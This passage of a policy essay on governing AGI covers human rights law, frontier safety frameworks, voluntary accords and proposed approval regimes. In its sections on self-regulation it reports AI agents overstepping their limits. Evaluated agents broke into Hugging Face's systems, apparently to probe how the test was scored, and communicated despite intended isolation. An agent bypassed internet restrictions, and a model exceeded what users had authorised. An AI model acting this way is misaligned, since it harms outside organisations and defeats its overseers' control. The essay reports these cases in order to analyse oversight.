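The treaty's exceptions cover much of what matters for AGI. The treaty does not cover national defence, so it would not apply to a superintelligence that a state built for its army. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. The treaty would presumably apply if an agent broke into a hospital's computers during a test, but it might not apply if AI agents did AI research for a year without incident.

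The treaty is also not yet in force. On 23 October 2026 the Treaty Database still listed the EU's ratification as the only one. The treaty will take effect a little over three months after four more follow. The United States has signed but not ratified, and China has not signed. A signature obliges a state only not to undermine the treaty while it decides whether to ratify. *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, from the legal news site Mondaq, overstates this effect by listing the treaty's duties as ones that signatories, including the United States, must meet.

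### The duty to protect life

Older treaties already bind most of the world's states. The European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both protect the right to life. Under both, the state must not kill people unlawfully and must take reasonable steps to protect them from being killed by others. Lawyers call the second duty a positive obligation.

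The European Court of Human Rights set out the usual test in *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher had become obsessed with a pupil and, after months of warning signs, shot the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police should have stopped him. The Court held that a state breaches the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life and failed to take reasonable measures within their powers. The family lost on this point because the police had too little reason at the time to think the teacher would kill.

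The *Osman* test, read literally, is little help against AGI, which threatens nobody in particular. But the Court applies a broader duty to dangerous activities. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip had buried nearby homes and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The Court found that Turkey had breached the right to life, and held that states must make and apply rules for licensing, running and supervising dangerous activities. This duty protects anyone living nearby, so nobody has to identify the victims in advance.

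A court applying these tests to AGI would probably find that governments know about the risk. In September 2023 the UK's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Immediacy is harder to show. In a 2024 climate case, the Court said it looks for a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat, reasonably close in time to the harm. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, as Negele and colleagues think plausible, the threat may be close enough, but experts still disagree about whether it is genuine.

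### Precaution when the risk is uncertain

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, try to avoid this disagreement by starting from the claim that the chance of human extinction from AI is uncertain but not zero. They write that most experts who warn about extinction say only that it cannot be ruled out, not that it is likely. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of language-processing researchers thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Plausibility is a low bar, but the argument needs only a plausible risk.

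The precautionary principle holds that when delay could have irreversible results, governments should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty. States have mostly applied it to the environment, notably in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Druzin and colleagues also argue that it is a general principle of international law, so it would bind states that never agreed to apply it to AI. They add that its origins lie in concern for human beings, which would make extinction a natural case for it.

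Under the right to life, states have a specific duty of precaution, so they cannot wait until a threat to life is certain before protecting people from it. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must therefore regulate AI development to reduce the risk of extinction. If they are right, the basic legal framework already exists, and governments that do nothing are in breach of it. Their paper also objects that neither the AI Act nor the Framework Convention directly addresses the risk of extinction. The EU's Code of Practice has since narrowed that gap by requiring its signatories to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

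The legal status of the precautionary principle is the most doubtful part of the argument. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact contours. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to settle whether the principle was part of customary law. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it so, but did not find that it already was.

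But the argument may not need a general principle, because the European Court has begun to apply precaution under the right to life. *Cannavacciuolo v Italy* (2025) concerned decades of illegal waste dumping near Naples. The Court held that Italy had to protect residents even though scientists could not establish exactly how the pollution had affected each person's health. There was little doubt, however, that the waste was dangerous. Experts disagree about whether AGI is dangerous at all, so a court would have to go much further than in *Cannavacciuolo*.

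Precaution can also count against regulation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle rule out every option, since doing nothing has risks too. If AGI would speed up cancer research, delaying it could lead to deaths. Supporters can reply that humanity would survive a late cure but could not recover from extinction. This reply justifies some delay, but it does not show how long the delay should last or what should end it.

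### AI systems that respect rights themselves

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) propose building human rights into AI systems. They would include only negative rights, which protect people from harmful interference such as killing or theft, and would start with those that already have wide support, such as the rights to life and property. Positive rights, such as a right to education, would remain the state's responsibility. Developers would still choose a system's goals, and human rights would limit how the system could pursue them.

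Under this proposal, a system's behavior respects human rights if, and only if, a designated body of adjudicators would find that it does under an agreed convention. The adjudicators would hear only a small share of cases. Their rulings would serve as the correct answers from which AI systems learn to judge their own plans, much as a spam filter learns from messages people have labelled.

Suppose the agent told to fill 20 posts considers buying applicants' stolen medical records. To comply with human rights law, it must predict how this would affect the applicants, recognise that an adjudicator would find a breach of privacy, and drop the plan. It must be able to do the same for plans that no court has considered. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that many systems could not do this and that simple ones would not need to. The understanding a system needs would depend on its autonomy and the risks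 it poses.

The proposal partly assumes that future systems will be good at predicting the effects of their actions, so it is better suited to AGI than to most current software. A general principle should also work better in new situations than a list of rules written after past accidents.

A system may foresee that a plan would violate human rights and carry it out anyway. Developers would have to make it reliably reject such plans, and a capable system searching through thousands of plans may find one that passes only because the learned test is wrong. Adjudicators can give correct answers only about plans they understand. Bajgar and Horenovsky offer no concrete technical solution, leave military uses aside, and say that other safety precautions may be needed. Their proposal would also do little about passive loss of control, because people who gradually hand decisions over to AI may never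 suffer an interference with their rights that an adjudicator would recognise.

### Companies, foreign laboratories and victims

Bajgar and Horenovsky place duties on developers, whereas existing human rights law mostly binds states, so nobody can sue OpenAI under the European Convention on Human Rights. The law still applies to developers indirectly, because states have a positive obligation to control dangerous companies and can do so through ordinary legislation, as they do with chemical plants.

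A bigger problem is that the states with the most important laboratories have accepted few of these duties in enforceable form. The United States is not a party to the European Convention. It ratified the International Covenant in 1992 but declared that the main articles would not take effect in its courts without further legislation. It also does not let individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it.

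Someone in Lisbon who feared harm from an AI laboratory in California could try suing Portugal, but Portugal cannot inspect the laboratory. Six young Portuguese people sued Portugal and 32 other states over climate change, and in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hold the other states answerable to them. The UN Human Rights Committee takes the broader view that states must control activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on lives abroad. On that view, the United States would owe a duty to people in Lisbon, but the Committee's interpretations are not binding.

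Even against their own government, people usually have to show that they are victims. In the 2024 climate case mentioned earlier, *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*, four older Swiss women and an association with over 2,000 members argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The Court applied the victim rule strictly to the women, rejecting their individual complaints because none had shown that climate change affected her severely enough. But it allowed the association to sue, and the association won under the right to private and family life.

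An association of people worried about AGI could bring a similar case. The Court justified its exception partly by the burden climate change places on future generations, and extinction would be worse for them. But the judges tied the exception to climate change, where scientists largely agree on the danger, and they might refuse to extend it to AGI.

### What a court could order in advance

Compensation is useless after an irreversible catastrophe, but a state can breach its positive obligations before anyone is hurt, by failing to prepare. The UN Human Rights Committee has stated that a state can violate the right to life by failing to address a foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. Most judgments on the right to life still come after deaths, as *Osman* and *Öneryıldız* did.

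Courts can act earlier, though. In the *Urgenda* case, a foundation sued the Dutch government in 2013 over climate change. In 2015 it won an order requiring the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, and in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order under the European Convention. A judge could make a similar order about AI before any disaster. But the first ruling in *Urgenda* took two years, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

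The Dutch judges could pick a figure because climate scientists and governments had already worked out roughly how much industrialised countries needed to cut emissions. There are no comparable agreed numbers for AI. A judge who found that a government had neglected the risk of AGI could order it to regulate, but would struggle to decide whether laboratories must stop at a certain amount of compute, admit outside evaluators or just publish a safety plan. The European Court also tends to let governments choose how to meet their obligations.

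The Framework Convention has the same weakness. Its drafters deliberately wrote its principles "at a high level of generality" so that states could apply them flexibly, according to the official explanatory report that Druzin and colleagues quote. A laboratory therefore needs other rules to know what it must do. Defenders can fairly reply that treaties are supposed to leave the details to legislation, and a general duty does give citizens a basis for criticising a government that has done nothing.

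### The UK committee's recommendations

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed such rules on 14 September 2026. It concluded that existing law puts responsibility on the organisations that use AI, although developers are often better placed to find and fix problems. The Human Rights Act 1998 applies only to public authorities, while private companies do nearly all AI development. The Equality Act 2010 may not reach a developer that sells only to other businesses. According to Mondaq's summary of the report, developers can also use contracts to exclude their liability, and the UK's strict liability for defective products, which requires no proof of fault, covers AI only when it is part of a physical product.

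The committee also found that victims have trouble using existing law. They may not know that AI played a part in a decision, and if they do, they may be unable to show how it harmed them or to afford a claim against a company. Regulators also cannot easily step in before harm occurs. The UK's AI Security Institute can test models only with developers' consent. The committee cited a July 2026 security incident at OpenAI as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions.

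The committee's main recommendation was an AI bill that would sort systems by risk and place duties on everyone from designers to users. In the press release *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, it called for bans on uses incompatible with human rights, prior approval for other high-risk systems, and a single independent oversight body with power to punish offenders. It also wanted the government to set a timeline for ratifying the Framework Convention. Most importantly for AGI, it recommended giving the AI Security Institute legal powers and requiring developers of powerful models to submit new ones for testing.

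The committee may have gone further and proposed banning the development of very powerful systems, such as AGI and superintelligence, that might evade human control. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026) lists this among the proposed prohibitions, but the committee's press release does not mention it, giving manipulation and the misuse of biometric data as examples of what to ban. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported that the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, had introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence a few days earlier. The government did not back the bill, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

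The committee started from human rights but proposed risk tiers and prior approval, which suggests that human rights law is more useful for justifying regulation than for writing the rules. Some critics of the approach accept much of the diagnosis. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single regulator might lack specialist knowledge of fields such as healthcare and apply the same rules to all of them. The UK's data protection regulator told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". That may be true of privacy, but data protection law was not designed to stop an AI system from escaping human control.

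The government had until 14 November 2026 to reply. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee, reported in its update *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline had passed without any commitments.

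## Relying on self-regulation by developers

While the British government was considering its reply to the committee, the leading AI developers had already written their own detailed rules for dangerous models. Supporters of self-regulation think this is appropriate. Many of the people who know how to test or restrain a frontier model work for a handful of companies. Those companies usually see a new ability well before outsiders do and can change a policy within days, whereas the EU AI Act took years to pass.

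Speed matters because rules can become outdated in unexpected ways. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) gives the example of "reasoning" models, which developers improve with a great deal of extra training after the main run. Many legal definitions of a frontier model predated this technique and would have missed these models, even though they were at the frontier. A company could have quickly corrected the same mistake in its own policy.

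Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also spread good practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He concedes that this approach, which he calls the Race to the Top, works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He does not think voluntary action is enough and also proposes binding law.

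### From capability threshold to safeguard

A frontier safety framework ties each promised safeguard to a capability threshold, which is a set level of a dangerous ability. If a model reaches the threshold, or the developer's tests cannot rule this out, the developer is supposed to add the safeguards for that level before going further. These safeguards might include software that blocks requests about pathogens, or stronger protection against theft of the model.

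OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 edition tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical threshold if it could open up new ones. For self-improvement, Critical means that AI can do AI research by itself, or that OpenAI makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches either threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. An internal advisory group reviews the tests and recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

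In 2026 OpenAI went through this process for cyberattacks. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached the High level, as a precaution. In August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, Reuters, August 2026). On 1 September it declared that Astra had crossed the threshold. Two days later it began releasing the model but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, Axios, September 2026). No legislature could have acted this quickly, but OpenAI had also written the threshold, chosen the safeguards and judged them adequate while preparing to sell the model.

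Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter measures for more dangerous models. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger Level 3, in May 2025, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define Level 4, including early-warning tests for it, by the time its models reached Level 3, but it released Claude Opus 4 without publishing those tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had published that change, but in a marked-up document that few people were likely to read.

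Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The developer still decides most of what its framework says, and it can weaken its promises if it publishes the change and its reasons.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a more important change on 24 February 2026, when the third version of its policy took effect. The new version dropped the pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, and it relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

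There is a reasonable argument for this. If only the most careful developer stops, the danger is about as great as before, and a less careful company now leads. One can also argue that a company should not keep a promise on its website that it does not intend to honor.

But the old pledge mattered most when rivals were close behind, because a company with a long lead loses little by pausing. The new policy removes the pledge when rivals are close. If several companies approach AGI at about the same time, they could all fully follow a policy like this one without any of them pausing.

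### The Hugging Face incident

Many of the duties in these frameworks apply before a release, but in July 2026 an incident occurred during a test. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

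METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

The case for self-regulation depends on developers seeing the evidence first. Here the victim saw it first, and OpenAI took four more days to connect the attack with its own test. OpenAI was not the only company to lose track of its agents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, some of them as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

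OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders investigate and for publishing a technical account within about six weeks of the attack. Other developers could learn from the mistake, and a company that expected to be prosecuted might have said much less. But the incident was already public when OpenAI discovered its own role, so this case is weak evidence of what a developer would disclose if nobody else had noticed.

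### The pauses and the shelved release

Both companies then slowed some of their work without an order from any regulator. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions, until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026).

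On 20 September an agent in a later OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said within days that it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, until it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) links the pause to this event, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

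OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

OpenAI gave up the revenue from a new product because of a fault that customers might not have noticed for months. This is the best evidence so far that a developer will act on bad test results. A similar fault matters for AGI because a system that ignores the limits of its authority becomes harder to control as its capabilities grow.

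There are two reasons not to give this too much weight. OpenAI chose when each pause began and ended, and the safeguards it added in August did not prevent the September incident. Shelving a release also does not by itself stop a company from using the model internally, where an agent that exceeds its authority could still do damage.

In November, nine months after withdrawing its pledge, Anthropic announced that it too would delay training. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico reported that the company would postpone the main training of its next model by six weeks, until January 2027, and use the time to improve security. It had already found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between finishing a model's training and using the results to make future models more capable. A company can still delay its work after dropping a promise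 to do so, but the public no longer knows in advance when it will.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, between the September pause and these announcements, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading, because the Accord covers today's frontier models and has no special rules for systems that surpass people. On the same day, Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

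The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists others who attended the meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

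The text is a page long and contains four main commitments, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. First, each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. These controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team will check that the controls work and fix any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will also check the controls. Fourth, a committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

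None of this has legal force, though Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops, but sets no date. It creates no official auditor and no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The four commitments contain no capability threshold and do not say when a company must stop training a model or keep it off the market.

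The auditor also assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls that work as designed could pass. Still, the Accord commits six rival companies to letting outsiders check their safeguards, and a company that refused would now have to explain why. Whether this changes much will depend on how the companies choose their auditors and how much they let the auditors publish.

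The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and set standards together, which Crowell & Moring warn may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. Rivals who agree to hold back their products risk breaching competition law, whatever their motives. Companies that want to slow down together may therefore need the government's permission, which is one reason voluntary restraint may not work without legislation.

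### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic had already gone further than the Accord on outside scrutiny. On 12 September Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that a month later six METR employees had desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

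Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand that METR remove certain kinds of information, but METR can object publicly without revealing the information. Anthropic plans to give other evaluators less freedom. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

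Reuters reported that, in negotiating these terms, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. The details of how a company trains its models can be both valuable to competitors and essential for judging the risk.

METR's first major findings after this came from a separate project that began before the embedded team arrived. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR thought AI itself was responsible for much of the increase. On benchmarks, the company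 had made as much progress in one year as in the previous two, a pace that makes a six-week delay look modest.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He may well be right, but the same reasoning would justify any company in hiding its most worrying evidence, and outsiders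 cannot tell when it is an excuse.

METR and Anthropic also disagreed about whether the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' November report. She wrote, in a remark quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in the company's policy appeared to have been crossed. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. The disagreement came to light only because outsiders had access.

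Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, whereas big banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures developed over decades. Anthropic could admit more evaluators, but they would still lack the authority of bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it is doing. METR can only publish its concerns.

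### Conflicts of interest and pressure from rivals

A developer that decides its own model is too dangerous to release loses money, and the people who make that decision usually own shares in the company. They are therefore tempted to treat an unclear test result as evidence that the model is safe. In November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in what NDTV described as potentially the largest such offering ever. New shareholders will probably be less patient with delays than the founders.

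Defenders of self-regulation reply that companies have a lot to lose from a disaster. A model that breaks into a customer's computers is bad for business, and a developer that causes deaths may not survive the lawsuits. This is a good answer for ordinary accidents, but a company can lose no more than everything it owns, and a permanent loss of control would do vastly more harm than that. Even a rational company would therefore take more risk than the public would want.

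Outside evaluators have a conflict of interest too. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but developers give it access and free use of their models, and they can choose another evaluator next time. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected how it designed the exercise and how hard it fought redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and any critic who depends on a company's cooperation would face similar pressures. A regulator with a legal right to enter a company's premises would depend on that cooperation much less.

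Pressure from rivals is harder to deal with because it affects even companies with the best intentions. Anthropic's change of policy in February is the clearest example. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but the least careful developer can still influence everyone else's standards.

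Amodei replies that companies also copy each other's good behavior, and events in September partly support him. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, according to the Indian news agency ANI, and 17 days after Anthropic made that commitment, the Accord promised outside assessment at six companies. Letting in a few evaluators is a small concession, however. Anthropic's six-week delay is a bigger one, and Punto Informatico reports that Amodei hopes competitors will copy that too. If they did, it would be much better evidence for a Race to the Top.

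### Private certifiers under government supervision

Ball's proposal keeps much of the flexibility of self-regulation but takes the final judgment away from the developer. A government would authorise and supervise private bodies that set safety standards. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would check whether it met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort liability for harm caused by customers misusing its models. Developers that did not join would remain subject to the ordinary law.

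If someone used a certified company's agent to defraud pensioners, the victims could still sue the fraudster, but they generally could not sue the developer for failing to prevent the misuse. To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to submit to inspections and follow the certifier's rules on matters such as testing, security and monitoring.

Ball wants several certifiers to compete, because nobody yet knows which methods work. One might rely on automated monitoring and another on on-site inspectors. He thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He would also have certifiers supervise whole companies rather than individual models, since developers now update models almost weekly. Supervision could then cover every model a company develops, including those it keeps for internal use, which the EU AI Act probably does not cover.

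Developers may choose the most lenient certifier. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bad securities. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, starting with government oversight of the certifiers. That oversight only works if the government can recognise a bad certifier, which requires some of the expertise the scheme was meant to let it do without. But OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* notes that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no private company can replicate.

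California's Senate Bill 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, followed much the same plan. In its original form, the state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself in court against claims for personal injury or property damage. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, supported the bill. The bill's original protection was broader than the one in Ball's paper, which covered only harm from customers' misuse. Critics of such protection argue that it deprives victims of compensation, and that fear of lawsuits is one of the few things that already makes developers careful.

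In the autumn of 2026 California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Ball's model combines official approval of private auditors with legal protection that gives developers a reason to submit to audits. A state can adopt the approval without the protection, for example by making audits compulsory.

Ball's bargain is weak for AGI because protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse has little to do with loss of control. If an agent escaped from a laboratory by itself, no customer would have misused it, so the developer would remain liable. This liability is a good incentive as long as the damage is small enough for a court to put right. A developer that expected to build superintelligence within a few years might not worry much about lawsuits or certificates, and it could decline to join a voluntary scheme.

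## Requiring approval before release and limiting the pace of development

Under an approval regime, a developer would need an official's permission to release a powerful model and, in stricter versions, to train one or use it internally. The developer could not opt out, as it can with Ball's certification scheme, or rewrite the requirements when they become inconvenient, as it can with its own safety framework. American law has not gone that far. The states that have acted require frontier developers to disclose what they are doing, and much of the 2026 debate in Washington was about whether the federal government should also be able to stop them.

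### What the state laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model they release, a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

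New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes before signing it, and the final law dropped that prohibition. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Amodei groups it with the other two as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents.

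Suppose a company finds that its new model can help attackers hack into banks, publishes the finding and releases the model with weak safeguards. If the company's own safety framework allowed the release, it has probably complied with the laws of California and New York. Customers and journalists would know about the danger, and victims might later sue, but neither state could have blocked the release.

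### From disclosure to approval

Anthropic supported all three laws. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in 2023 and 2024 it seemed possible that AI would one day threaten millions of lives, but nobody knew what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Detailed rules might have burdened companies and still missed the real risks. Disclosure would produce evidence that lawmakers could later use to write narrower rules.

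By June 2026 he thought the evidence existed. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he believed had shown how AI could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and thought serious risks from AI acting by itself might come not long after. The evidence is much stronger for hacking than for loss of control, where his case was still mostly a forecast. The Hugging Face attack a month later made that forecast more credible.

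Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until it has shown the agency, through analysis and test flights, that the design meets safety standards. If a fault appears later, the agency can ground every aircraft of that type. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model in the same way. Reversing a release is easy while the model runs only on its developer's servers, but no agency can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the check before release matters far more for models that can be downloaded.

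Anthropic published a legislative framework alongside the essay. It would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Aviation is an imperfect comparison for AGI because AI systems can do harm before they are released. An airliner endangers few people until it flies, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Regulation that began at release would have missed this. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, accordingly shifted the focus from releases to development and called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

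### Five principles for a federal law

In November Amodei set out five principles for frontier AI legislation, which Stanton (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Under the first, a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents, but could give the most sensitive information to evaluators or regulators instead of publishing it.

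The second principle is mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, carried out by government agencies or private organisations they license. If a model presented an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, its training or its use inside the company. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The third principle would put evaluators inside every frontier company, like those METR has at Anthropic. They could work for the government or a licensed private body.

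The fourth is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. For a set period after a company trained a significantly more capable model, nobody could use it to improve future frontier models. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile opinion piece, Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. Work on safety and security would probably be exempt. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

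The fifth would tie further progress to safety. An agency would set capability thresholds and specify the safeguards a model must have at each one. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, and Hot Air reports that he would give the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already evaluates AI models.

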